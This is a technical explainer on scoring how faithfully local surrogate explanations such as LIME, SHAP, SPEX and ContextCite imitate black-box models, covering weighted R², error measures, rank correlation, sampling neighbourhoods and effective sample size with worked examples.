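# Measuring the local fidelity of surrogate explanations

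## Local surrogates and what it means for one to be faithful

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. Random forests and neural networks can combine thousands of quantities in ways that nobody can follow by looking at their parameters, whereas a person can read a short linear formula term by term. If the formula gives nearly the same outputs as the complicated model for inputs close to the one in question, its coefficients describe how the complicated model behaves there. Local fidelity is how closely the two models' outputs agree near that input. We call the complicated model the black-box model, written f, because the person explaining it uses only its inputs and outputs, and we call the simple model the surrogate, written g.

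Gruber and Kopper point out in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* that a surrogate simple enough to read will generally lack the flexibility of the model it imitates, so it can't be expected to fit well over the whole input space. Restricting it to one neighbourhood makes a good fit easier to achieve, since even a very crooked curve can look nearly straight close up. But the explanation then covers only one prediction. A feature that matters a great deal across the dataset may have no influence at this particular input, or vice versa.

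Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local surrogate method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They considered local fidelity essential, meaning that an explanation must correspond to the model's behaviour near the input. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The LIME explanation of one prediction rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation had exposed the classifier's reliance on a quirk of the data. But a surrogate is evidence about the classifier only if it imitates the classifier accurately, which a fidelity score is meant to measure.

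### The LIME recipe

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* has an example small enough to follow by hand. The black-box model is a deep decision tree that labels YouTube comments as spam or legitimate. The goal is to explain why it gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99.

LIME first makes perturbations, which are changed copies of the input, here by deleting words from the comment at random. A row of ones and zeros records which of the seven words remain in each copy. LIME then runs f on every copy. Of the five copies that Molnar prints, the two that keep "channel!" score 0.99 and the three that lack it score 0.17. Next, LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Molnar measures closeness as the share of words that remain, so a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.86 and a copy missing three has a weight of 0.57. Finally,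 LIME fits a linear model that predicts f's output from the rows of ones and zeros, giving heavier copies more influence. The model's coefficients are the explanation, with a large positive coefficient for "channel!" and zero for "visit" and the smiley.

In general form, Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the surrogate that minimises a sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

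G is the family of permitted surrogates, such as all linear models. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g, and L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For linear surrogates L is the weighted squared loss, summed over the perturbed samples:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The black-box model takes each sample as z, an actual text, image or table row, while the surrogate takes z′, a readable version of the same sample made of ones and zeros. A kernel gives the sample its weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of one kernel width and 0.02 at two.

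The penalty in the original text experiments is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum under this penalty is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimate their coefficients by least squares. The person asking for the explanation chooses K. A small K makes the surrogate easier to read but usually a worse imitation of the model.

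Ribeiro and colleagues described two ways the method can fail. If f is strongly curved even close to x, no sparse linear model will be faithful. The readable features can also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent image regions cannot capture. They proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing the estimate to the user.

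### What counts as "near" by default

The recipe doesn't specify how to perturb an input or how fast the weights should fall with distance. The official LIME package for Python has defaults for both, which vary by type of data.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses in detail how the LIME package samples points for tabular data. The package first cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each sample, it picks a bin at random for every feature, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The draw does not depend on x, the row being explained, so the samples do not form the cloud around x that a newcomer would expect. The package uses x only afterwards, when it records for each feature whether the sample fell into the same bin as x. The surrogate is fitted using only these yes-or-no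 entries, and each sample's weight depends on how many of them are "no".

If a user switches the binning off, the samples come from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data. Another option, off by default, moves the centre to x. In *LIME*, Molnar calls sampling from the middle of the training data problematic, but sees one advantage in it, which is that some samples are more likely to get a different prediction than x does. A surrogate can't learn anything if every sample gets the same prediction as x.

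The package perturbs text and images by removing parts of them. For a text, it picks a random number of distinct words, from one to all of them, and deletes every occurrence of each. For an image, it divides the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and switches each patch on or off with equal probability. It fills the patches that are off with a replacement colour, called a baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues described using grey, but the package uses each patch's own mean colour unless the user chooses another.

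| Data | How a sample differs from x | Distance | Kernel width | Samples | Weight if half the features change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Values from other bins | Euclidean | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 5,000 | 0.64 |
| Text | Words deleted | Cosine × 100 | 25 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Images | Patches replaced by a baseline | Cosine | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

The last column can be calculated from the others using the package's kernel, which is the square root of the one in the 2016 paper, so the weights fall more slowly. These neighbourhoods are large. A typical perturbed image is missing half its patches but still has half the weight of the original. In tabular data, even a row that differs from x in every feature has a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of features.

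Binning also affects fidelity because the surrogate gives the same output for all rows with the same pattern of yes and no, while f may vary a good deal among them. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that a surrogate on binary inputs does not strictly approximate a function of continuous inputs, because the two have different domains. For a linear f, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that the average coefficients of tabular LIME are proportional to the partial derivatives of f at x, but also that the surrogate's local error is in general bounded away from zero. The coefficients can therefore rank the features sensibly even when the outputs of g and f differ, and a score based on outputs will measure only that difference.

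### The general form of a fidelity score

Every score of local fidelity needs a distribution of points on which to compare f and g, a measure of their disagreement at each point, and a rule for combining the points into one number. With an average as the rule, the score is

E over z drawn from Q of [ ℓ(f(z), g(z)) ]

where Q is the evaluation distribution and ℓ is the disagreement at one point. It might be the squared difference of the outputs, the absolute difference, or simply 1 when f and g assign different classes and 0 when they agree. Instead of averaging, one can take the worst case, or divide the total squared error by the variation in f's outputs, as R² does. If g works on ones and zeros, g(z) means its output for the readable version of z.

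Han and colleagues define a surrogate g in the same way, as the member of a simple family with the lowest expected loss over a chosen neighbourhood. They show that LIME and seven other popular explanation methods, several of them based on gradients, fit this description and differ only in neighbourhood and loss. They conclude that searching for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood. A local fidelity score is likewise incomplete without the neighbourhood it refers to.

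Measuring local fidelity involves two distributions that are easy to confuse. The fitting distribution is the one used to estimate the surrogate. It includes the kernel weights, because a sample with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the fit. The evaluation distribution is the one used to score how well the surrogate agrees with the model. The two can differ, but in practice they are often the same. For example, the LIME package returns an R² computed on the same samples and weights it used for the fit.

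Such a score can be misleading because g may have overfit a small sample. Held-out points, which play no part in the fit, guard against this, but Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that splits its perturbations into training and test sets. Even held-out points, if they come from the fitting distribution, test g only in the areas sampled for the fit. Testing whether g follows f in the region that matters to the user requires choosing that region separately. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) do this in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They fit the surrogate first, then draw points uniformly from a ball around x and score the agreement there, so the ball has no influence on the surrogate. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library for explanations, has a warning that applies when this step is skipped: a high score may only mean that the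 generated points were too easy, or that the weights left an area too small to be interesting.

Fidelity is also distinct from accuracy, stability and plausibility. Accuracy compares f with the truth, while fidelity compares g with f, so a faithful surrogate of a mistaken prediction reproduces the mistake. Stability means that a second run with fresh random samples gives the same coefficients. It is one of the concerns behind work on uncertainty in LIME, such as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), but a stable surrogate can still fit badly. Plausibility means that the reasons look sensible to people. "Posting" is an absurd reason to call someone an atheist, but a faithful explanation would include it if the classifier used it.

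### A running example

We can work out a simple example exactly. Let the black-box model be f(x) = x², with a single feature, and the input to explain be x = 1, where f gives 1 and the true slope is 2. We draw perturbations by adding normal noise of standard deviation s to the input, weight them equally, and fit a straight line by least squares. This is an easier setting than the package's default for tables because there is no binning and the samples are centred on the input.

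Write a perturbed point as z = 1 + su, where u is a standard normal variable. Then

f(z) = 1 + 2su + s²u²

The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of z and f(z) divided by the variance of z. Because u and u² are uncorrelated, the squared term contributes nothing to the covariance, and the slope is 2s²/s² = 2 for any amount of noise. The line must also pass through the average point. The average of z is 1 and the average of f(z) is 1 + s², which gives

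g(z) = 2z − 1 + s²

With s = 1, this is g(x) = 2x, the wide surrogate. With s = 0.1, it is g(x) = 2x − 0.99, the narrow surrogate. Both have the correct slope, so a user who reads only the coefficient gets the same explanation from either, that the output rises twice as fast as x near this input.

As imitations of f they are quite different. The tangent to the curve at the input is 2x − 1. The narrow surrogate runs 0.01 above it and the wide surrogate runs a full 1 above it, so at x = 1 itself, where f gives 1, the narrow surrogate gives 1.01 and the wide one gives 2. At any point the gap between model and surrogate is

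f(z) − g(z) = (z − 1)² − s²

The wide surrogate therefore meets the curve at 0 and 2, and the narrow one meets it at 0.9 and 1.1. The narrow surrogate is closer to f within about 0.71 of the input, and the wide one is closer everywhere beyond that distance.

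## Weighted R² and average error

A surrogate may match f closely at one perturbed point and poorly at another, so a fidelity score has to combine the errors at many points into one number. The most common choice is R², the coefficient of determination, which compares the surrogate's squared error with the variation in f's outputs. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the usual measure of how well a surrogate adheres to the black-box model. The alternatives are average errors, which are in the units of f's output, and rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the outputs.

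### The formula for R²

Suppose the evaluation points z₁, …, zₙ have weights w₁, …, wₙ. Then

R² = 1 − [ Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² ] / [ Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − f̄)² ]

where f̄ = Σ wᵢ f(zᵢ) / Σ wᵢ is the weighted average of f's outputs.

The numerator is the weighted squared loss that LIME minimises when it fits the surrogate. The denominator is the same loss for a surrogate that predicts f̄ everywhere. Since f̄ is the constant that minimises this loss, the denominator is the smallest loss possible without using any feature. The ratio is the share of that loss that remains when g uses the features, and R² is the share that g removes. Dividing both sums by the total weight turns them into the weighted mean squared error of g and the weighted variance of f, and leaves the ratio unchanged. Changing the units of the output, such as from kilograms to grams, also leaves it unchanged.

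A sample with a small weight can still have a large influence on R². For example, suppose f outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on three perturbed samples, g outputs 0.85, 0.75 and 0.5, and the samples' weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average of f's outputs is 0.79, the numerator is 0.0225 and the denominator is 0.0818, so R² is 0.72. The third sample has a fifth of the first's weight but supplies 80% of the numerator and 85% of the denominator, because f's output there is far from both g's output and the weighted average, and the formula squares these differences.

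An R² of 1 means that g reproduces f exactly at every point with a positive weight. At 0, g has the same squared error as the constant f̄, so using the features has not reduced the error. Below 0, g has a larger squared error than the constant, and there is no lower limit. The documentation for *r2_score*, a function in scikit-learn, the Python library that LIME uses for its regressions, gives an example of each case. If the true outputs are 1, 2 and 3, then predicting 2 each time scores 0. Predicting 3, 2 and 1 scores −3, because the squared errors add up to 8 and the constant's add up to only 2. The score is not symmetric, because it divides by the variation of f, not that of g.

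### The score that LIME returns

LIME computes the R² it returns from the same samples and weights it used for the fit. The calculation is visible in *def explain_instance_with_data()*, a copy of LIME's fitting function in TensorWatch, a Microsoft debugging library. The function fits a ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients, and then calls the regression's scoring method. For scikit-learn's *Ridge*, that method returns the coefficient of determination, R².

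R² can't be negative on the fitting samples. Setting every coefficient to zero and the intercept to f̄ incurs no penalty and gives an R² of exactly 0. The regression minimizes the sum of error and penalty, so its error is never larger than the error of this constant. The package's score therefore can't show that a surrogate is worse than a constant. R² can be negative only when someone scores g on other points or with other weights, or obtains g by another method.

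Overfitting also makes in-sample scores too high. Even if f's outputs had no relation to the features, a least-squares fit with p features and n equally weighted samples would reach an R² of about p/(n − 1) on average. For tables, LIME by default keeps at most 10 features and draws 5,000 samples, so this is only about 0.002. For images, the default limit is 100,000 features, which in practice means every patch. With 100 patches and the default 1,000 samples, the average R² would be about 0.10, and it would rise to about 0.50 if the user cut the number of samples to 200 to save time.

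The effect is smaller when f does depend on the features, but it doesn't go away. Least squares has roughly (1 − p/n) times the squared error of the ideal linear surrogate on the samples it was fitted to, and roughly (1 + p/n) times on fresh samples. With 100 patches and 1,000 samples, an in-sample R² of 0.60 therefore corresponds to about 0.5 on fresh samples. The ridge penalty reduces the overfitting a little. Unequal weights increase it, because a few heavily weighted samples largely determine the fit and the effective number of samples is smaller than n. Feature selection also increases it, since LIME picks the features on the same data.

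In-sample R² is uninformative when a surrogate has enough coefficients to fit any set of outputs exactly. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) explains which sentences of a long document led a language model to its answer. One of its surrogates has 98 features, one for each sentence, but was fitted on only 32 perturbed copies of the document. Ordinary least squares could fit those 32 points exactly, so its in-sample R² would be 1 whatever the language model did. *ContextCite* uses the lasso instead and compares the two methods by their errors on held-out copies. The lasso gave an accurate surrogate after far fewer calls to the model, since only a handful of sentences usually mattered.

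Besides R², LIME's function returns g's prediction for the original input, and with a verbose setting it also prints f's prediction. Comparing the two is a useful check that takes no extra work. For the wide surrogate of x², they would be about 2 and 1, which clearly shows that the surrogate fits poorly at the input.

### Steep and flat regions

For the running example, we can work out R² exactly. Suppose the noise has the same standard deviation s when we fit the surrogate and when we score it, with equal weights. With z = 1 + su, the gap between model and surrogate at x = 1 becomes s²(u² − 1). The square of the standard normal variable u has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the mean squared error is 2s⁴. The outputs of f are 1 + 2su + s²u², and their variance is 4s² + 2s⁴. The first term comes from the slope of the curve and the second from its curvature. A straight line captures the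 first and misses the second, so

R² = 1 − 2s⁴ / (4s² + 2s⁴) = 2 / (2 + s²)

The narrow surrogate (s = 0.1) scores 0.995 and the wide one (s = 1) scores 0.667. This agrees with the impression that the narrow surrogate is more faithful near x = 1, though each was scored on its own noise.

Now move the explained input. At a general x the least-squares line has slope 2x, the gap is still s²(u² − 1), and the mean squared error is still 2s⁴. Only the variance of f changes, to 4x²s² + 2s⁴. This gives

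R² = 2x² / (2x² + s²)

| Input x | Noise s | Mean squared error | Its square root | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 0 |

The first three surrogates have the same error but very different R² scores. At x = 10 the curve is so steep that an error of 1.41 is small compared with the variation in f's outputs. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so there is no linear trend for the surrogate to capture, and R² is 0 for every value of s, even though the mean squared error, 2s⁴, approaches 0 as s shrinks. With s = 0.01, the surrogate at x = 0 is the constant 0.0001 and its typical error is 0.00014. It approximates f very closely in that neighbourhood and has the correct slope, but its R² is still 0.

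For s = 1, a score of 0 at the bottom of the curve is fair, because the outputs of f often range from 0 to 4 there and the surrogate, which outputs 1 everywhere, misses all of this variation. For s = 0.01, f has almost no variation to miss. R² compares the error with the variation of f, so it gives a low score both to a surrogate that fails to follow real changes in f and to one in a region where f hardly changes.

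Flat regions are common. A random forest's output is a step function, constant between its thresholds, so it doesn't vary in a small enough neighbourhood. As Gaudel and colleagues point out, a surrogate fitted there gives every feature zero influence, which is correct but of little use. The denominator of R² is also zero in such a region. scikit-learn avoids the division by returning 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 otherwise. In its own example, the three true outputs are all −2, a single prediction is off by 0.00000001, and the score is 0. Rounding error can therefore change the score from 1, the best possible, to 0, the worst that LIME ever returns.

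ELI5's documentation advises against trusting an explanation if the surrogate approximates the black-box model poorly. This is sensible, but a low R² isn't enough to show that the approximation is poor. The user also needs to know the variance of f or the size of the error. If both are tiny, an explanation showing that no feature matters locally may well be right. R² can also be near zero because the kernel is so narrow that almost every sample loses its weight.

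### Errors in the units of the output

The simplest remedy is to leave out the denominator and report the error itself. There are three common versions:

- Mean squared error: MSE = Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σ wᵢ
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE
- Mean absolute error: MAE = Σ wᵢ |f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)| / Σ wᵢ

RMSE and MAE are in the same units as f's output, so an RMSE of 0.05 on a probability means g is typically off by about five percentage points. RMSE gives more weight to rare large gaps. If g is off by 0.01 at 99 points and by 1 at the hundredth, MAE is 0.02 but RMSE is 0.10. A user who cares about the worst misses will prefer RMSE. In the running example, where the gaps vary only moderately, RMSE is 1.41s² and MAE is 0.97s².

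These errors work well in flat regions, where R² fails, but in any small neighbourhood they make surrogates look better than they are. At x = 1 with s = 0.01, the best constant surrogate has an RMSE of only 0.02, even though it implies that x has no influence on the output, which actually rises twice as fast as x. The fitted line has an RMSE of 0.00014, more than a hundred times smaller. It is therefore worth reporting the surrogate's error alongside the error of the best constant, which is the standard deviation of f. Readers can also calculate R² from these two numbers.

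In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) explained three types of classifier on five tabular datasets, varying the kernel width from 0.1 to 4. For each explanation, they drew 50,000 synthetic samples around the input and calculated the RMSE between the classifier's probabilities and the surrogate's. On the Wine dataset with a naive Bayes classifier, LIME's average RMSE rose from 0.009 at a width of 0.1 to 0.652 at the package's default width (2.7 for this dataset) and 0.848 at a width of 4.

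A surrogate that always predicts 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5 on a probability, so at the two larger widths LIME's surrogates did worse on average than a constant chosen without looking at the classifier. R² would also have shown this. The variance of a probability is at most 0.25, so an RMSE of 0.848 implies an R² of −1.9 or lower. LIME's own score can't fall below 0, so it would not have shown the problem.

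At a width of 0.1, an RMSE of 0.009 may reflect an excellent fit, or the classifier may hardly vary at that distance. Comparing surrogates of the same classifier on the same samples is safer than interpreting one RMSE alone, because the variation of f is the same for each surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues made this kind of comparison. Their method fits a surrogate made of several linear pieces to samples drawn close to the input, and it had 64.8% less error than LIME on average. Part of this gain comes from the more flexible surrogate, which is harder to read than a single list of coefficients.

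The size of an error also depends on the output scale. Many explanations of classifiers use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p, because a linear formula can give values outside the range from 0 to 1, which are valid logits but not valid probabilities. An error of 1 logit moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.99 only to 0.996. A classifier whose output moves between 0.999 and 0.9999 is practically flat in probability but varies by 2.3 logits. R² should therefore be reported with its scale, since a region can be flat on one scale and not on the other.

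#### Turning an error into a score

An error gets smaller as fidelity improves. To obtain a score that rises instead, one can use

1 / (1 + MSE)

which is 1 for a perfect surrogate and approaches 0 as the error grows. It looks like R² but has no comparison with a constant built in, and on probabilities this makes it very generous. The surrogate that always answers 0.5 has gaps of at most 0.5, so its MSE is at most 0.25 and its score is at least 1/1.25 = 0.8. It scores exactly 0.8 if the classifier outputs only zeros and ones. If the probabilities near the input stay between 0.3 and 0.7, it scores at least 0.96. Even a surrogate that answers 0 whenever f gives 1, and 1 whenever f gives 0, scores 0.5. Someone who reads 0.9 as "90% faithful" is therefore badly mistaken.

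The rescaled score also depends on the units, unlike R². Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use and a surrogate has an RMSE of 100 thousand British thermal units. Measured in thousands, the MSE is 10,000 and the score is 0.0001. Measured in millions, the same surrogate has an RMSE of 0.1, an MSE of 0.01 and a score of 0.99. If someone reports only this score, the reader can recover the MSE as 1/score − 1 and should then compare it with the variance of f.

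### Rank correlation

Sometimes a user only wants to know which changes to the input would affect the output most. Spearman's rank correlation suits this question. It sorts the evaluation points once by f's output and once by g's, and measures how well the two orders agree. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two positions of point i. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

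Rank correlation depends only on order, so adding a constant to g or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change it. The wide and narrow surrogates in the running example put every set of points in the same order, so they have the same rank correlation with f. With s = 0.1 around x = 1, that correlation is practically 1. With s = 1 it is about 0.90, because about 16% of the points fall below zero, where the curve rises again to the left and the line keeps falling. At x = 0 the surrogate is constant, so there is no order to compare and the correlation is undefined.

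Because rank correlation ignores scale, a surrogate that predicts a drop of 0.001 in a probability when the true drop is 0.9 can still have a perfect score. Like R², rank correlation can also be misleading in a flat region, since it gives differences in the eighth decimal place the same importance as large ones. But it can be used to compare explanations that don't predict outputs at all, such as lists of importance scores in arbitrary units.

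### Scores for surrogates of language models

Researchers now measure the fidelity of language model explanations with both R² and rank correlation. The features are usually the words or sentences of a prompt, and the perturbations remove or mask some of them. When the model generates text, f is typically the probability that the model gives its original answer to the altered prompt, or a logarithmic version of that probability.

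Cohen-Wang and colleagues score each sentence of the context by its coefficient in a linear surrogate. To evaluate the scores, they remove random sets of sentences and record the probability of the original answer each time. They predict the effect of each removal by summing the scores of the remaining sentences. The Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities is the linear datamodeling score, which they borrowed from research on tracing predictions to training examples. They fit the surrogate to logits but evaluate it against probabilities, which would distort an RMSE but does not affect the Spearman correlation, because it depends only on rank order.

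The score also let them compare ContextCite with methods that don't predict a probability: the model's attention weights, the size of its gradients, the similarity in meaning between a sentence and the answer, and the effect of removing each sentence alone. R² and RMSE would not have allowed a fair comparison. The tests covered up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 perturbed copies per explanation, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives, and more copies improved it further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

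A high score here means that the surrogate can rank removals by how much they hurt the answer. Someone who wants to know whether the answer would survive a particular removal needs R² or an error measure, because the size of the predicted effect matters too.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses R² without kernel weights. The method looks for interactions, which are combinations of words whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns a positive review into a negative one, but the word isn't positive in itself. The surrogate therefore has terms for groups of words as well as single words. R² is defined over all 2ⁿ ways of masking n features, but *SPEX* estimates it on 10,000 random masks for each input and averages the results over inputs.

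We can calculate how much an interaction costs a surrogate without such terms. Suppose f outputs 1 if k particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, and the masks remove each word with probability one half. The best linear surrogate then has an R² of

k / (2ᵏ − 1)

In this case, the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.67 for two words, 0.43 for three and 0.27 for four. If the output instead depends on whether exactly one of two words is missing, as with a double negative, the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0. More samples don't help, because the limit comes from the surrogate being linear.

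On prompts too long for the older interaction methods, SPEX reconstructed the outputs about 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. The evaluation used movie reviews and two question-answering datasets. However, SPEX needs about 20,000 calls to the model for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls by a factor of about ten. It first fits an ensemble of decision trees to the masked outputs, then extracts the important interactions from the trees. It defines R² in the same way and estimates it on 1,000 test masks per input. Its surrogates were 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso on single features. The lasso stopped improving as the number of training masks grew, as one would expect if interactions limit its score.

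Both scores are computed on random test masks instead of the samples used to fit the surrogate, which matters more for these flexible surrogates than for a short linear formula. But the neighbourhood is very wide. If a review has 512 words, a random mask almost always leaves between 220 and 290 of them, and the full review practically never occurs. A high R² shows that g can predict f's output for heavily damaged versions of this one text, but it is weak evidence about how f's output changes when a reader deletes a single word.

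### Scores in use in 2026

Recent papers use different scores. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses unweighted R², averaged over the inputs of a dataset. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) uses kernel-weighted R² for LIME and a variant of that score for SHAP, another explanation method, which gives each feature a share of the prediction based on its average effect when added to other features.

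| Work | Score | Evaluation points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weighted R² | The fitting samples | How much of f's variation does g reproduce on its own samples? |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | Unweighted R² | Perturbed samples, near and far alike | How much of f's variation does g reproduce across the whole cloud? |
| Nanduri and colleagues, for LIME | Weighted R² | Perturbed samples, mainly near ones | How much of f's variation does g reproduce close to the input? |
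| Nanduri and colleagues, for SHAP | 1 − MSE/variance | The original inputs | Do the features' shares add up to the prediction? |
| Shrestha and colleagues | RMSE | Synthetic samples within a radius | How far off are g's probabilities? |
| Kang and colleagues; Butler and colleagues | Unweighted R² | Random masks | How much of f's variation does g reproduce with about half the input missing? |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Rank correlation | Random removals | Does g put removals in the right order? |

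Plain LIME can have a low R². Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used it to explain a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. The average R² of the linear surrogate ranged from 0.243 on Digits, a set of handwritten numerals, to 0.886 on Diabetes. On California Housing it was 0.297, although repeated runs gave almost identical coefficients, with a stability score of 0.999. A surrogate built from a neural version of a decision tree reached 0.960 on the same dataset, which is strong evidence that the linear form limited the fit there. These scores don't show that LIME's errors were larger on Digits than on Diabetes, because each R² divides by a different variance. The score also ignores the kernel weights used in the fit, so it penalises a surrogate for errors on distant samples that had little weight.

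The SHAP results show that measured fidelity can depend heavily on the choice of evaluation points. Nanduri and colleagues report a fidelity of 1.00 for SHAP explanations of a neural network that detects faults in power systems, and conclude that the explanations are faithful. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP had an R² below 0 in the earlier SPEX experiments, meaning it predicted worse than a constant, and use the lasso as their baseline instead. The two results come from different models and data, and also from different tests. The fault-detection score compares each prediction with the sum of its own SHAP values and the average output, without perturbing any inputs. For exact SHAP values, this sum always equals the prediction, so a score of 1.00 confirms that the numerical approximation worked. The test with random masks measures how well the same kind of explanation predicts the model's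 output when features are missing.

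## Reweighting distant samples or sampling nearby

A fidelity score is only local if the points that count towards it lie near the explained input. LIME draws points widely and gives the distant ones little weight, while the running example draws points close to the input and weights them equally. The two approaches can give exactly the same score with unlimited samples, but with a few thousand, LIME's approach can leave almost no points with enough weight to affect the score.

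### Turning weights into a sampling distribution

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, convert any weighted loss into an unweighted one. Let P be the distribution that the samples come from, π the kernel and ℓ the disagreement between f and g at one point. Then

E over z from P of [ π(z) ℓ(f(z), g(z)) ] = Z · E over z from P̃ of [ ℓ(f(z), g(z)) ]

where P̃(z) = π(z)P(z)/Z and Z is the average weight under P. The new distribution P̃ simply draws each point more or less often, in proportion to the weight it used to have. Since Z is a constant, the same surrogate minimises both sides. If the loss includes a penalty of strength λ on large coefficients, its strength becomes λ/Z in the unweighted version. In R², Z appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Gaudel and colleagues had proved the same identity for LIME a year earlier.

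In the running example, suppose we draw points around x = 1 with noise of standard deviation 1, then weight them with the LIME package's kernel at a width of 0.1. The noise density and the kernel are both bell curves, and their product is another bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0995. The weighted fit therefore converges to almost exactly the narrow surrogate, even though the same points with equal weights would give the wide one.

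The conversion is also simple for images. With Euclidean distance and the kernel from the original LIME paper, a copy with k missing regions has weight exp(−k/σ²). This weight is a product of one factor per region, which is 1 if the region is present and exp(−1/σ²) if it is missing. Keeping each region independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) therefore gives the equivalent unweighted distribution. Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial.

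### Effective sample size

The identity concerns expectations, which a finite sample only estimates. If P rarely produces points where π is large, a handful of samples will carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate will be poor however many samples there are in total. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all n weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight is far larger than the others. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the values are independent and each has variance v, their weighted average has variance v/n_eff, the same as a plain average of n_eff values. For example, three samples with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.4 equally weighted samples.

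For the wide draws in the running example, n_eff is about 14% of n, so 5,000 weighted points are equivalent to about 700 points drawn directly from the narrow distribution. This loss is tolerable, but it compounds with every additional feature. If we add independent features with the same noise and kernel width, 5,000 points are equivalent to about 100 with two features, 14 with three and 2 with four. This is one reason distance weighting works poorly on data with many columns. *LEMON* (Collaris, Gajane and colleagues) also describes LIME explanations as less robust and less faithful in high dimensions.

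Tan and colleagues calculate how small the weights become for an image with 20 regions and a kernel width of 0.25. A copy missing one region has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing 10 regions has a weight of e⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME switches each region on or off with equal probability, so most copies are missing about half of the regions. Only 21 of the 2²⁰ possible copies, or 2 in 100,000, are missing at most one.

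LIME always includes the original image as its first sample, with a weight of 1. Among 1,000 samples, the nearest altered copy is typically missing three or four regions and has a weight of about 10⁻²¹ or less. The effective sample size is therefore 1 to many decimal places. The original image is the only sample with non-negligible weight, and it can't show how f responds to changes.

### What LIME's defaults do

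By default, LIME's image explainer combines the width of 0.25 with cosine distance rather than Euclidean, so this arithmetic does not describe the package as most people run it. The cosine distance between the original and a copy that keeps m of d regions is 1 − √(m/d), which is at most 1. For a half-masked copy it is only 0.29, so the copy keeps half the weight of the original.

The table compares the settings for an image with 20 regions and 2,048 samples, the first of which is the original image. The Euclidean rows use the kernel in *GLIME*, and the cosine row uses the package's kernel. The last column is the weighted average number of missing regions that unlimited sampling would give.

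| Distance and width | Weight, one region missing | Weight, half missing | Effective sample size | Average regions missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 0.25 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1 | Almost 0 |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 0.018 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Euclidean, 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Euclidean, 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 2,031 | 9.8 |
| Cosine, 0.25 (default) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1,830 | 9.2 |

In the third row, the original image has about half the total weight. Without it, the effective sample size would be about 43.

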